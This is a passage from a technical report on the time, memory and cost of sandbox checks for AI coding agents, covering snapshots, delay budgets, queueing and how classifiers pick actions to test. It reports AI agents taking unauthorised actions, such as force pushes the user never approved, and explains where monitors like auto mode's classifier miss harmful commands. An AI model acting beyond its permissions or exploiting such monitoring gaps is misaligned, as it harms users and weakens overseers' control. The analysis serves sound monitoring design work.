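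Guo and colleagues tested copying prepared sessions of chip-design software, which loads slowly and holds a lot of data in memory. Copying a session of one design program took 1.03 s, compared with 86.5 s for saving the session and loading it into a new process. On a larger design, copying took 3.0 s instead of 185.7 s. The copies also share memory, so six copies of the smaller session used 70% less memory than six separate sessions at the start, and 56% less after each had done some work. Two copies of the larger session used 24% less after some work. This would make it practical to test an action on a copy of a system with a database or server running, while the original stays untouched. The tests replayed fixed sequences of tool operations without a language model, so they don't show what a coding agent would gain.

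### When saving files is enough

Many agents don't need saved memory to return to an earlier state. *SPROUT* (2026), a training system for coding agents, runs every command to completion and forbids background processes, so everything that persists between turns is on disk. SPROUT saves the changed disk blocks after each turn and starts a fresh virtual machine from them when it needs to go back. The drawback is that the agent can't leave a server running between commands.

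The simplest way to save files is to copy them all. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Yan (2025) built a prototype that copies the workspace only before commands that might change it. With a 250 MB workspace, a package installation took 6.51 s instead of 4.69 s. Yan reports an overhead of 14.5%, but the two times give 39%. At the same speed, copying a 3.5 GB container image would take about 25 s. The prototype rolls back only commands that end with an error, so it would keep the result of a destructive command that succeeds. Catching that case would require a judge, which would add its own time to the copying.

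Layered file systems avoid the full copy, but some of them make the run slower. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) presents BranchFS, which creates a new branch of the workspace in under 0.35 ms, whatever its size, and accepts a small set of changes in less than 1 ms. When Zhong and colleagues used BranchFS in a build of the Linux kernel, it added more than two minutes to a job that normally takes 20 seconds. BranchFS sends file operations through an ordinary program outside the kernel, and a build performs a very large number of them. BranchFS therefore keeps s very small but increases r.

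Zhong and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own file system, YoloFS, which works inside the kernel. On the same job, YoloFS was as fast as an ordinary file system, except that it took another 3.5 s at the end to apply changes to more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, the standard layered file system in Linux, was 18% slower than YoloFS and couldn't create more than about 50 snapshots.

Layers can also slow reading as they accumulate, since the system may have to search several of them to find a file. *TClone* (2026) reports that reading data from below the top layer took about 1.3 ms with no layers stacked above it and 5.7 ms with 50. A check that removes its snapshot after each decision keeps the stack short. The problem is greater for a system that saves every step for later inspection.

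### The time and memory of the run itself

CAPER's 81 ms comes from small benchmark projects. For larger ones, *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of Claude Code on coding tasks from real repositories, covering 111 tasks with one model and 33 of the same tasks with another. Shell commands took 4 to 6 s on average, while reading or editing a file took less than half a second. The median shell command could be much faster than the average, because a few long commands can account for most of the time. Running tests took up 73.3% of all shell time with one model and 44.5% with the other, and installing packages took about 10%. So the judge is likely to be the slowest part of a check on most commands, but the run is slower when the command starts a test suite.

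Agents also often repeat their tests. In 85% of the tasks with one model and 97% with the other, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row. If a checker discarded each run and then let the agent repeat it, it would double the most resource-intensive part of the work.

Starting a new sandbox for each check would take even longer. In Zheng and colleagues' runs, starting the container and the agent program took minutes, or 31% to 48% of the total task time. Most of that time was spent adjusting file ownership in the container image, and larger images took longer. A typical image was 3.5 GB, and the largest was 17.3 GB. Several containers on a machine can share one image, but different projects need different images, and the 114 in the study occupied 456 GB. Reusing a running sandbox or copying one that is already prepared is therefore much faster.

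Memory limits how many sandboxes fit on a machine. The agent program needed about 185 MB, but commands raised the total to peaks of 2 to 4 GB. If the operator reserves memory for every peak, a machine with 128 GB can hold 32 to 64 instances. Processors are less limiting, since that many instances would use less than 36% of the test machine's processor capacity.

The memory peaks last only a second or two, so an operator could reserve less memory and run more agents at once. But if several peaks coincide, the operating system may stop a process to free memory, which can destroy an agent's progress. Searching files raised memory use by 4.5 MB on average and Git commands by 13.5 MB, while test runs reached 518 MB at the 95th percentile with one of the models. So the commands that take longest to check also tend to need the most memory.

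A check that keeps the result of its run uses the agent's own container and needs little extra memory, while a check on a separate copy needs memory for a second instance. If each agent had its own 4 GB checking sandbox on top of its 4 GB container, the 128 GB machine would hold 16 agents instead of 32. A shared pool of checking sandboxes would waste less memory, because most agents don't need one at any given moment, but an agent might have to wait for a free one.

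### Three worked examples

Besides these measurements, the examples below assume that the check blocks 1% of actions, a sandbox costs $0.10 an hour, a full test suite takes five minutes, and every ordinary command takes 5 s, the middle of Zheng and colleagues' range. The short-command example uses CAPER's times for the sandbox and the judge. The test-suite and replay examples use E2B's times for copying and restoring a running system.

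| Check | Calculation | Total time | Time added by the check | Added cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short command, run kept | 0.5 + 5 + 3.2 + 0.01 × 0.97 | 8.7 s | 3.7 s | $0.0014 |
| Same command, run discarded and repeated | 0.5 + 5 + 3.2 + 0.97 + 0.99 × 5 | 14.6 s | 9.6 s | $0.0016 |
| Full test suite on a separate copy | 1.1 + 300 + 0.4 | 301.5 s | 301.5 s | $0.0084 |
| Replay of twenty earlier steps | 0.4 + 20 × 5 + 3.2 | 103.6 s | 103.6 s | $0.0042 |

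For the short command, the judge accounts for most of the added time and nearly all of the added cost. Replacing CAPER's snapshot with one as fast as DeltaBox's would save about a third of a second. Repeating the command adds more time than any of the sandbox's own work does.

The test suite in this example uses no judging model, because each test either passes or fails. Saving and copying the state takes only 1.5 s of the 301.5 s, so faster snapshots would make almost no difference. To save much time, the operator would have to run fewer tests or run the suite less often. The suite occupies one of the machine's 32 places and up to 4 GB of memory for five minutes.

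The replay figure is probably too high for many sessions, since agents spend many steps reading files, and each read takes less than half a second. The alternative to replaying is to save a snapshot after every step and restore the one the investigator wants. At E2B's speed, twenty snapshots take about 21 s and replace 100 s of re-running. If each snapshot delays the agent, saving them all is worthwhile only when the chance of needing a replay is above about one in five. At DeltaBox's speed, they take 0.2 s, so saving them is worthwhile even if only one session in 500 needs a replay.

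Restoring a snapshot also avoids the risk that a replay departs from the original session. If a twenty-step replay diverges early, the later steps start from a state the agent never saw, and the time spent on them may be wasted. *SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents recover from errors, starts each attempt from a restored state, which it first compares with recorded outputs, database values and file fingerprints.

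## How much delay an agent's work can absorb

A delay budget is the extra time that checks may add to an agent's work before the result comes too late to be useful. It depends on how long the work takes without checks, how many steps it involves, and how long the user or another system will wait. If a step takes t seconds on average, a check adds d seconds, and the operator checks a share q of the steps, the work becomes longer by the fraction

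q·d / t

If each of an agent's steps takes 10 seconds and each check takes 4, checking every step makes the work 40% longer, and checking one step in ten makes it 4% longer. If each step takes only 2 seconds, the same checks make the work 200% and 20% longer, respectively.

### How long agents run

The coding tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured took a median of 8.1 minutes, but everyday requests are often much shorter. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex for their own work. Half of the requests finished within 38 seconds. The mean was 4.3 minutes because a few requests ran much longer, with 1% taking more than 43.9 minutes. The median request involved 2 tool calls, and a tenth involved 30 or more.

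Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) timed ten agent applications in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* and found that runs lasted from seconds to several hours. Coding tasks often took more than ten minutes, and an agent doing machine-learning research could take hours.

Agents also lose a little time around each tool call, even without a sandbox check. Zhu and colleagues measured this overhead in Codex by subtracting the command's running time from the time between the model's request and the result. The overhead, which can include permission approval, scheduling and starting the shell, was 0.13 s at the median and 10 s at the 99th percentile. They suspect that approvals cause many of the longest delays. CAPER takes about 3.7 s to check a short command, nearly 30 times the median overhead, so users would probably notice if it checked every command.

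Rare long delays matter more when a request makes more calls. If each call had an independent 1% chance of a 10-second delay, a request with 2 calls would have at least one such delay about 2% of the time, and a request with 30 calls about 26% of the time. An operator should therefore measure delay over whole requests, including the slowest few percent.

### Working out a budget

Suppose an 8.1-minute task has 46 steps, or one every 10.6 s. Checking every step at 3.7 s each adds about 170 s, or 35%, while checking only 8.5% of the steps adds about 15 s, or 3%.

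These inputs come from different studies. The 8.1 minutes is Zheng and colleagues' median, while the 3.7 s combines the sandbox and judge times that Wu and colleagues measured on small benchmark projects. The 8.5% is the share of ordinary actions that the fast first stage of Anthropic's auto mode flagged. The 46 steps are an assumption, but a plausible one, since Yuan, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Workload Characterization*, ran Claude Code on five benchmarks and found averages of 12 to 62 turns per task in most configurations. Checking every step would add 9% to the task's duration at 12 steps and 47% at 62.

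Running times also vary even without any checks. When Zheng and colleagues ran one task three times, it took 222, 259 and 402 s. With that much variation, a user would hardly notice another 15 s, but 170 s is almost as large as the 180 s gap between the fastest and slowest runs.

Faster agents have less time for checks. In *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026), coding tasks averaged 7 to 36.9 steps and 21.5 to 95.4 s, depending on the benchmark. At the upper end of both ranges, a step takes about 2.6 s. Checking every step of such a task would add 137 s, more than doubling its running time, while checking 8.5% of the steps would increase the running time by 12%.

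An operator can also set the allowed delay first, then calculate how many checks fit within it. If checks may add 10% to the 8.1-minute task, there are 49 s for checking, enough for 13 checks, or 28% of the steps. For the 95.4-second task, a 10% delay leaves time for only two checks.

### How long users and services will wait

There is little direct evidence on how long people will wait for an agent, and even less on how they react when a check delays a single action. Most of the relevant experiments concern conversation. In the 2025 study *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents*, 54 participants talked with virtual agents that replied after different delays. Of these participants, 57% chose an agent with a 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 61% chose one with a 6.5-second delay as their least favourite, compared with the 33%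 expected for each if they had chosen at random.

People may be more patient with written answers. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) found that participants used a language model in much the same way whatever the delay, and one considered a 20-second wait normal because the answer was long. Participants in an experiment have a reason to finish, though. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made chatbot users less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable effect on how they voted on the answers. An operator who relies on user ratings could therefore miss the harm that slow checks do.

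Agent users often turn to something else while they wait. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) found that developers working with AI spent about 4% of their time waiting for its output. One of them spent these waits on Twitter, so a short delay may take up more working time than the wait itself. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) reports interviews with 12 regular agent users about what they do during waits of 15 seconds to several minutes and what makes those waits a burden. The findings help with designing the interface but don't give a maximum delay.

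For a person waiting at a screen, a cautious limit on added delay is therefore a few seconds per request. Ten per cent of Zhu and colleagues' median request time is 3.8 s, which is enough for one check. The operator can then adjust the limit based on how often users interrupt or abandon their requests.

Agents that work unattended can absorb much more delay. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed developers whose agents were in regular use or on trial. Of the 53 systems for which developers answered the question about delay, 66% could take minutes or longer to respond, and 17% had no set limit. These figures come from developers, not users, and cover the whole response. Pan and colleagues also studied 20 deployments in detail, and 15 of them could run without anyone waiting, some in hourly or overnight batches. In the survey, 68% of the agents took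 at most ten steps before a person stepped in. Ten checks at 3.7 s each take 37 s, so an agent with several minutes to spare can have every step checked.

A long check can be expensive even in an overnight run. Model providers keep the earlier text of a session in a cache and charge about a tenth of the normal price to reread it. Zhu and colleagues found that caches began to lapse after pauses of more than five minutes, and that almost all had lapsed after an hour. A typical step rereads about 119,000 tokens, which costs $0.06 with the cache and $0.60 without it at the Claude Opus prices they list. A five-minute test suite could cost far more in model fees than the $0.0084 estimated earlier for the sandbox. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the harness could refresh the cache during long pauses.

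Time-critical services can tolerate the least delay. Five of the 20 deployments Pan and colleagues studied needed real-time responses, including two voice agents. A 3.7-second check is too slow for a normal spoken exchange, so a voice agent needs rules or a fast classifier to check most actions.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that works this way. Fast checks that use no language model settle most cases, and only 3.1% of actions go to a model that takes 1.2 s to judge them. In a typical run with two actions, this reduces the average delay from 2.4 s to 0.073 s. But if the two decisions are independent, about 6% of runs wait at least 1.2 s, while the rest hardly wait at all. A service with a strict deadline has to plan for the slower runs.

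### The model's share of the running time

A check causes less delay if part of it runs while the agent is waiting for the model. Estimates of this waiting time vary widely, partly because studies differ in what they count. The agent framework alone can also change the result considerably. *AgentLens* (Hong, 2026) ran the same 11 coding tasks on ten frameworks using the same remote model service, and waiting for the model took from 47% to 78% of the running time, depending on the framework.

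| Study | Work measured | Model's share | What the study counts as running time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding tasks from real repositories | 40–45% | Model, tools and start-up |
| Zhu and colleagues | Developers' everyday requests | 41% | Model and tools |
| Hong | Eleven coding tasks | 47–78% | Model, tools and planning by the agent program |
| Yuan and colleagues | Five benchmarks | 71–98% | Model and tools |

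Without start-up, the model's share of Zheng and colleagues' totals rises to about 65% with one model and 80% with the other, much closer to Yuan and colleagues' range. Yuan and colleagues also ran their models on their own two graphics processors. In their tests, the model's share was 96% to 98% on a data-analysis benchmark but as low as 71% on one that required many web searches.

Zhu and colleagues' 41% is a share of total hours, so long commands weigh heavily in it. The 4% of tool calls that took more than a minute accounted for 85% of tool time. Tool time also includes calls that start another agent or ask the user a question. In a typical step, the model took 4.9 s and the tools 0.1 s. The typical step is more useful for planning checks, because the agent usually spends several seconds waiting for the model before its next action.

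### Hiding the delay

Taking a snapshot while the model is generating its next response, as Dong and colleagues do, carries little risk. It would cut only 0.35 s from CAPER's 3.7 s delay, but about a second for a system that saves a whole virtual machine. Chang and colleagues recommend this timing because a snapshot taken between commands can have less memory to save. One sandbox in their study used up to 28 GB during compilation and tests, much of it temporary.

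The system has to take the snapshot before it knows what the model will ask for, so it may take one that the next action doesn't need. *TideSand* (2026), which undoes tool calls that overload a shared machine, tries to predict when a snapshot will be useful. It takes one only when the machine is busy, the sandbox's recent calls suggest heavy use, and the snapshot should be quick compared with a normal call. A safety check would have to predict harm instead, which is difficult before there is an action to judge.

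*SpecBox* (2026) starts the sandbox that the agent will probably need while the model is still thinking. Wrong guesses waste memory and processor time. *AOSpec* (2026) also runs likely actions before the model requests them, each in its own copy of the environment. It uses a result only if the model then requests exactly that action and the original environment hasn't changed. The time saved can't exceed the head start. With a head start of 4.9 s, a 5-second command would seem to take 0.1 s, but a five-minute test suite would still take about 295 s. A checker could use the same method to gather evidence early, but it would sometimes run actions that the model never requests, so the copies would need to be cut off from outside systems.

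The harness could save more time by running the judge while the model generates its next reply. It would give the agent the command's output right after the trial run, without waiting for the judge to read the effects report. CAPER's judge takes 3.2 s and a typical reply takes 4.9 s, so the verdict would usually arrive before the reply was finished. The harness would hold the next action until the verdict arrived. If the judge blocked the command, the harness would discard the reply, remove the output from the session and restore the snapshot.

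The main risk of releasing output before the verdict is that a password in it would already have gone to the model's provider. CAPER now withholds all output until the verdict. It already marks text that looks like a credential, so it could withhold only output that contains such text, but this would miss secrets in an unfamiliar format.

Longer checks can run while the user reads the result. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median pause before a user's next message was 1.4 minutes, and a tenth of the pauses lasted more than 20.6 minutes. A full test suite would often finish in that time, but the user might publish a faulty change first.

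### Letting reversible steps go ahead

A system can also reduce delay by letting reversible steps proceed provisionally and holding only the step that would make their effects permanent. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes a system in which a weaker model does the work and a stronger one reviews it. The weaker model may take several steps in a row. Reads run immediately, but the system holds the first action that would change something. The stronger model then reviews the sequence, keeps the steps before the first mistake and discards the rest. It can also correct the faulty action, which avoids another call to the stronger model.

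This system lets a sequence of reads proceed without review if the sequence reaches the maximum length. That is reasonable for accuracy, because a read changes nothing, but risky for security, because one of the files could contain a password.

With a snapshot, file changes are reversible too. An agent could edit files and run tests for twenty steps, then wait for a check only when it tries to send the result to a shared repository. That check takes 3.7 s, while checking all twenty steps would take 74 s. But if the check finds a problem, the agent may have to repeat all twenty steps, which takes 212 s at 10.6 s each.

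| Chance that a step needs undoing | Expected delay, every step checked | Expected delay, one final check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 76 s | 42 s |
| 3% | 80 s | 100 s |

The final check is faster when faults are rare, but the advantage disappears at a fault rate of about 2%. These figures are for an agent that starts over after a fault in any step and makes no mistakes the second time. If the system saved a snapshot after each step, the agent could keep the work done before the fault and lose about half as much on average. However, the final check would probably take longer than 3.7 s because the judge would have to read twenty steps.

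Provisional execution works only if the system holds every effect that can't be undone. *Cordon* (2026) points out that a late check has more evidence but may no longer be able to prevent such effects. Sistla and colleagues' Tether holds network requests and also pauses any background process still running after its command ends, until the verdict is in. If one route out of the sandbox stays open, a step that the system treats as provisional may already have had effects that can't be undone.

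### Queues, bursts and slow checks

When several agents share a checking sandbox, a check may have to wait for earlier ones to finish. For one sandbox that takes checks in order of arrival, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average time from request to verdict as

W = S / (1 − ρ)

where S is the average length of a check and ρ is the utilisation, the share of time that the sandbox is busy. The formula assumes that checks arrive independently and at random, and that their lengths follow an exponential distribution, with many short checks and a few long ones. With 5-second checks and 80% utilisation, W is 5/0.2, or 25 s, of which 20 s is waiting. At 50% utilisation it is 10 s, and at 95% it is 100 s. If every check took exactly 5 s, the average at 80% utilisation would be 15 s.

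Waiting for a busy sandbox can use up a delay budget that looked generous. In the example with 46 steps, an agent that tests 8.5% of its steps requests a check about every two minutes, so twenty such agents would keep one sandbox about 80% busy. Each agent's four or so checks would then take 98 s in total instead of 20 s, adding 20% to the task instead of 4%. If the agents shared four sandboxes through one queue at the same 80% utilisation, the average time per check, including waiting, would fall from 25 s to about 9 s.

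Under the same assumptions, checks on the single sandbox take 25 s on average, but 1% take more than 115 s. An operator who promises a response within a minute would therefore need lower utilisation.

Bursts of requests cause delays even when average utilisation is low. If ten agents request 5-second checks at the same moment, the last one waits 45 seconds to start, even if the sandbox was idle beforehand. This can happen when a scheduled job starts many agents together. Choi and colleagues found that faster model responses can make agents' tool runs overlap more, so switching to a faster model may lengthen the queue for checks.

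Long checks can also delay short ones in the same queue. Chang and colleagues found this delay among tasks that use the same component, which can differ in duration by a factor of 32. A 5-second command queued behind a full test suite could wait five minutes. A separate sandbox for test suites prevents this, but it sits idle when there are none to run.

The judge can also become a bottleneck. When Yuan and colleagues raised the number of agents that could use one model server at once from 15 to 25, the output speed for each request fell from about 30 to 10 tokens per second because the sessions no longer fitted in GPU memory. A judge running on the same server would slow down at the busiest times, so the operator may need to reserve separate capacity for it.

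## Which signals pick out the actions to run

A suspicion score is a low-compute estimate, made before any run, of how likely an action is to be harmful. To choose what to run in a sandbox, an operator also needs to know how likely the run is to change the decision. `git push --force` deserves a high suspicion score because it can overwrite the history on a shared server, but running it without network access would reveal little that the command doesn't already show. `make` looks ordinary, yet a run may show that it deletes the source code. The operator therefore needs signals of how much damage an action could do and separate signals of how much its text leaves out.

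### Signals available before a run

The type of action is the easiest signal to get, because the agent's request to the harness already names the tool. *PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes a checking system that starts with written rules about types and targets, such as allowing reads of ordinary files and denying writes to system configuration. According to Fokou, these rules settle most actions. A pattern matcher and a small classifier examine the rest. Unclear cases go to a language model, up to 100 times a day by default, and then to a person. In Fokou's own tests, the system blocked 98.9% of attacks across 280 cases, but tests on attacks are a poor guide to how the rules would sort ordinary commands.

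Reversibility mainly determines when a check has to happen. PARALLAX saves the affected data before an overwrite, deletion, configuration change or database write, so that an operator can undo the change later. Fokou recommends human approval for outside actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. But an action's reversibility doesn't indicate whether running it in a sandbox would reveal anything.

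Whether an action reaches outside the workspace is a signal of how serious it could be. In the default sandbox, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex examines only requests to go outside the workspace. Wu and colleagues point out that most of the harms in their benchmarks would never reach this reviewer. For example, a script that deletes the project's own source code stays inside the workspace, so the reviewer would not examine it.

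Another signal is whether the command runs code that its text doesn't show. The command's name often indicates this, as with `make`, `python3 scripts/check-deps.py` or `./tool`. The code's origin also matters, because the input to auto mode's classifier includes scripts that the agent wrote during the session but not scripts that came with the repository. The classifier is instructed to judge what the agent's scripts do.

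A model may also be more likely to approve a harmful action when the command is familiar. When Wu and colleagues' approver had no observed effects to judge from, harm occurred in 1 of 24 tasks that hid the damage in a compiled program, 3 of 26 that used a single script, 7 of 26 that used a Makefile, and 7 of 26 that used a chain of scripts. These counts are small, but they suggest that an approver is less likely to approve an unreadable program than an ordinary build command.

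Operators can also use a fast classifier's score, which combines several of these signals, or the stage of the task, such as exploring the code or preparing to finish.

### How auto mode selects actions

Claude Code's auto mode sorts actions by type before a classifier scores any of them. File reads and searches pass because they are on a fixed allowlist of tools that can't change anything. Edits inside the project have a separate exemption, so routine coding isn't delayed. Users can add rules for particular commands, such as running a code formatter. The classifier examines everything else, including calls to outside services, file operations elsewhere on the machine and requests to start another agent.

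Users' own rules can undermine this sorting. Anthropic found that by June 2026, about half of active command-line users had created a rule allowing some shell commands. Many of these rules allowed every shell command, or everything run through an interpreter such as Python, whatever the code did. Auto mode ignores the broad rules that Anthropic has listed, but Anthropic acknowledges that the list will always be incomplete.

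Auto mode's classifier begins with a fast filter that outputs a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to lean towards blocking. An action runs if the filter doesn't flag it. For flagged actions, the model processes the same input again and reasons step by step before deciding. This second stage reuses nearly all of the cached prompt, so most of the extra compute goes to the reasoning. It doesn't run the command in a sandbox, so it adds no evidence about the command's effects.

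Anthropic's March 2026 tests measured errors after the filter alone and after both stages.

| Test set | Error | After the filter | After both stages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls | Blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real unauthorised actions | Missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | Missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

Suppose the filter misses a share m₁ of harmful actions, and the reasoning stage clears a share m₂ of the harmful actions it receives. The miss rate after both stages is

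m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

The false-block rate is f₁·f₂, where f₁ is the share of harmless actions that the filter flags and f₂ is the share of those flagged actions that the reasoning stage then blocks. Anthropic's figures imply that f₂ is about 5%, and that m₂ is about 11% for the unauthorised actions and 4% for the synthetic ones.

The reasoning stage can only clear actions that the filter has flagged. It doesn't review the ones the filter missed, so the combined miss rate can't fall below the filter's own miss rate, m₁. Even with perfect reasoning, 6.6% of the unauthorised actions would still run.

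Using a sandbox run in place of the reasoning would leave the same limit. If an operator used gpt-oss-safeguard's verdicts to choose which commands to run from Wu and colleagues' tasks with hidden damage, 85.3% of the harmful commands would never reach the sandbox, no matter how reliable its results were.

However, a filter that sends actions to a sandbox can be much stricter than one that blocks them, because a false alarm adds only a few seconds and doesn't stop the work. Without the observed effects, Wu and colleagues' approver blocked 52.0% of the harmless twins when it read only the command and 61.8% when it read the full session history. Those rates are too high for a final decision, but a filter with the same rates would send over half of the harmless commands to the sandbox, where the observed effects would clear nearly all of them. Reading the full history also reduced the share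 of dangerous tasks that ended in harm from 44.1% to 17.6%, so even this strict filter would let some damage through.

A sandbox run also wouldn't fix most of the misses that Anthropic examined, because the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" hasn't necessarily agreed to a force push that rewrites the branch's history. Running the command would confirm an effect that the classifier already understood. Such cases need a better judgement of permission, or a question to the user.

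The exemption for edits may also cause misses. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test of 128 ambiguous permission scenarios that found a miss rate of 81.0%. Some of the harmful changes got through as file edits, which the classifier never examined. This is a second-hand account of deliberately difficult cases, so the 81.0% isn't an estimate for ordinary work. But it does show that exempting a type of action limits detection just as a filter does, because no later stage can catch what the exemption lets through.

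### Later figures and checks of the system's state

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands planted in its study with paid testers. It also reported a two-week trial in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. After Anthropic revised the classifier, the miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

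These results aren't directly comparable with the 17% from March. The planted commands were clearly dangerous and the attacks were synthetic, while the 52 actions in March came from real work where the agent had misjudged what it was allowed to do. Anthropic's August article also gives no new false-block rate, so it doesn't show whether the classifier catches more because it blocks more actions overall.

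Most of the changes gave the classifier facts about the system, such as the repository's status before a `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted work, or whether the destination of a push is public, private or trusted. Looking up these facts takes much less time and compute than running the command, and can distinguish identical commands that would have different effects.

Lookups work only when the designer knows in advance which fact matters. For example, the repository's status shows what `git reset --hard` would discard, but not what a project's `make clean` would delete.

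### Selecting by score or by stage

*SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tests selective checking on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks based on real software issues. It measures whether the agent solves the task, not whether it causes harm, and its checks compare candidate actions instead of running them. It is therefore indirect evidence about sandbox checks, but it tests whether a score that takes little compute can find the steps where extra effort helps.

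In SWE-VERIFIER, a small language model gives each proposed action a score from 0 to 1. If the score reaches a threshold, the agent executes the action. If not, the agent proposes alternatives, the small model scores them, and the agent executes the best one.

Zou and colleagues define the gain from such a comparison as

Δ = E[max Q(a)] − E[Q(a)]

where Q(a) is the chance of eventually solving the task after action a, E is the average over the candidates that the agent might propose, and max picks the best of them. If three candidates lead to success 70%, 72% and 74% of the time, choosing the best gains 2 points over choosing at random. If the chances are 20%, 50% and 80%, it gains 30 points. A step deserves a check when the gain outweighs the cost. The small model can't observe Q, so its score is only a substitute.

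To train the small model, the researchers replayed candidate actions from points in successful sessions, recorded the output, and had a stronger model score the candidates with that output in view. The small model learned from 30,000 of these examples to predict outcomes from text. This moves the work of running actions into training, but the predictions can still be wrong about code the model hasn't seen.

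With MiniMax-M2.7 as the agent, SWE-VERIFIER compared candidate actions at 3.43% of steps and raised the share of tasks solved from 75.47% to 77.20%, at 1.09 times the cost of running the agent alone. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it compared candidates at 3.59% of steps and raised the share from 72.60% to 74.27%, at 1.13 times the cost. When MiniMax-M2.7 instead judged its own candidates at every step, it solved 75.27% of tasks at 3.35 times the cost.

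The improvement is eight or nine tasks out of 500 with each agent. That isn't much larger than the variation between runs, which was ±1.40 points for MiniMax-M2.7 without checks and ±0.87 with them. Zou and colleagues also chose the threshold for MiniMax-M2.7 using 202 of the benchmark's tasks. They set the threshold for DeepSeek without tuning, so its result is a fairer test. The costs exclude running the small model, even though it scores every step.

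Checking more often sometimes made the agent worse. Alone, the agent solved 68.48% of the 202 tasks. With one version of the verifier, it solved 72.28% when the verifier compared alternatives at 0.47% of steps, but 67.16% when it compared them at every step. A poor comparison can replace a good action with a worse one. A sandbox check avoids this fault because it doesn't choose a substitute, although it can still block a good action.

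In a preliminary experiment, Zou and colleagues selected steps by task stage instead of by score. A separate model labelled the stage, and MiniMax-M2.7 chose from five candidates at each selected step.

| Steps selected | Share of steps checked | Tasks solved | Relative cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 75.5% | 1.00 |
| Every fifth step | 21% | 75.0% | 1.39 |
| While exploring the code | 41% | 76.0% | 1.68 |
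| While fixing the fault | 9% | 76.2% | 1.35 |
| While testing the fix | 33% | 76.4% | 1.97 |
| At the end of the task | 4% | 76.6% | 1.29 |
| Every step | 100% | 76.0% | 2.32 |

Checking at the end of a task gave a success rate 1.6 points higher than checking at every fifth step, with about a fifth as many checks. Each result with checks comes from one run, so the ranking of the stages could change if the experiment were repeated. The savings are clearer than the gains in success, although they don't account for running the model that labelled the stages.

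How far an agent has progressed through a task is more useful for deciding when to test its code than for deciding which commands need a trial run. The end of the task is a sensible time to run tests because the checker can examine the whole change, but by then it is too late to stop a command that sent a password to an outside server thirty steps earlier.

### How many tests to run

A tester who has chosen a step must still decide how much to run there. Software companies faced this problem before coding agents existed, because a large project may have far too many tests to run them all after every change. *Predictive Test Selection* (2019) describes a system at Facebook that learned from past test results which tests to run. According to Facebook, a model estimates the probability that each test will fail for a given change, and the system skips the tests that are very unlikely to fail.

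The system halved the cost of testing while reporting over 95% of test failures and over 99.9% of faulty changes. The second figure is higher because one failing test is enough to expose a faulty change. If the system has an independent 95% chance of selecting each failing test, it misses 5% of changes that break one test but only about 0.01% of those that break three.

This protection is weaker for harmful commands. If a selector sends 95% of them to the sandbox, the other 5% run unchecked, and later actions may not reveal the harm in time.

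Past failures are also an incomplete guide. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (2026) notes that how often a test has failed is a useful signal but can't identify tests that fail for the first time. The study instead uses features such as how often a file has changed and what the current change contains. A selector trained only on past agent incidents would similarly be weak at identifying actions that cause new kinds of harm.

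Recent coding agents choose which tests to run by tracing which tests a change can affect. *PerfAgent* (2026), a system for making existing code faster, records which code each test executes and reruns only the affected tests. This cut the number of tests run by 66% to 99% on one benchmark and by 47% to 98% on another. If all the tests in a five-minute suite took equally long, a 90% cut would reduce the run to 30 seconds.

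Alonso, Yovine and Braberman (2026), in *TDAD*, build a map between code and tests without running the tests first. They score each link as

0.7·w + 0.3·c

where w depends on the kind of link and c on how certain it is. A test of the changed function scores 0.97, a test that reaches it through other functions scores 0.66, and a test that only imports the changed file scores 0.49. The agent looks up the changed files in the map and runs the tests listed there.

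In an experiment on 100 programming tasks with a small model, the map reduced the share of previously passing tests that the agent broke from 6.08% to 1.82%. Telling the agent to write tests first, without giving it the map, increased the share to 9.94%. But two tasks account for 390 of the 407 failures that the map appeared to prevent. In one, the agent broke 12 tests instead of 322. In the other, it produced no patch, which removed 80 failures from the count. The share of patches that broke at least one test was 30.2% without the map and 33.3% with it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that the map prevents faults in general.

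*Synapse* (2026) calls a selection of tests "safe" if it includes every test whose outcome the change can affect. A selection can be unsafe if the map or the recorded runs leave out dependencies. Synapse repairs written instructions for agents and uses selected tests only as a screen before a separate validation suite. A coding checker could likewise run selected tests during the work and the full suite before anyone accepts the change.

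A checker also needs to know who wrote the tests. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) distinguishes a project's existing tests from those an agent adds with its own code. If the agent has misunderstood the task, its tests may contain the same misunderstanding, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing the existing tests.

### When the type of action should override the score

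A score computed only from a command's text is the same whenever the command is the same. If `make clean && make` is destructive in one case and harmless in another, no threshold on that score can select only the destructive case, and training a better classifier on the same text doesn't help.

Some types of action therefore need a run whatever their score. CAPER applies the broadest such rule by running every shell command. An operator with less capacity could use narrower rules, such as these:

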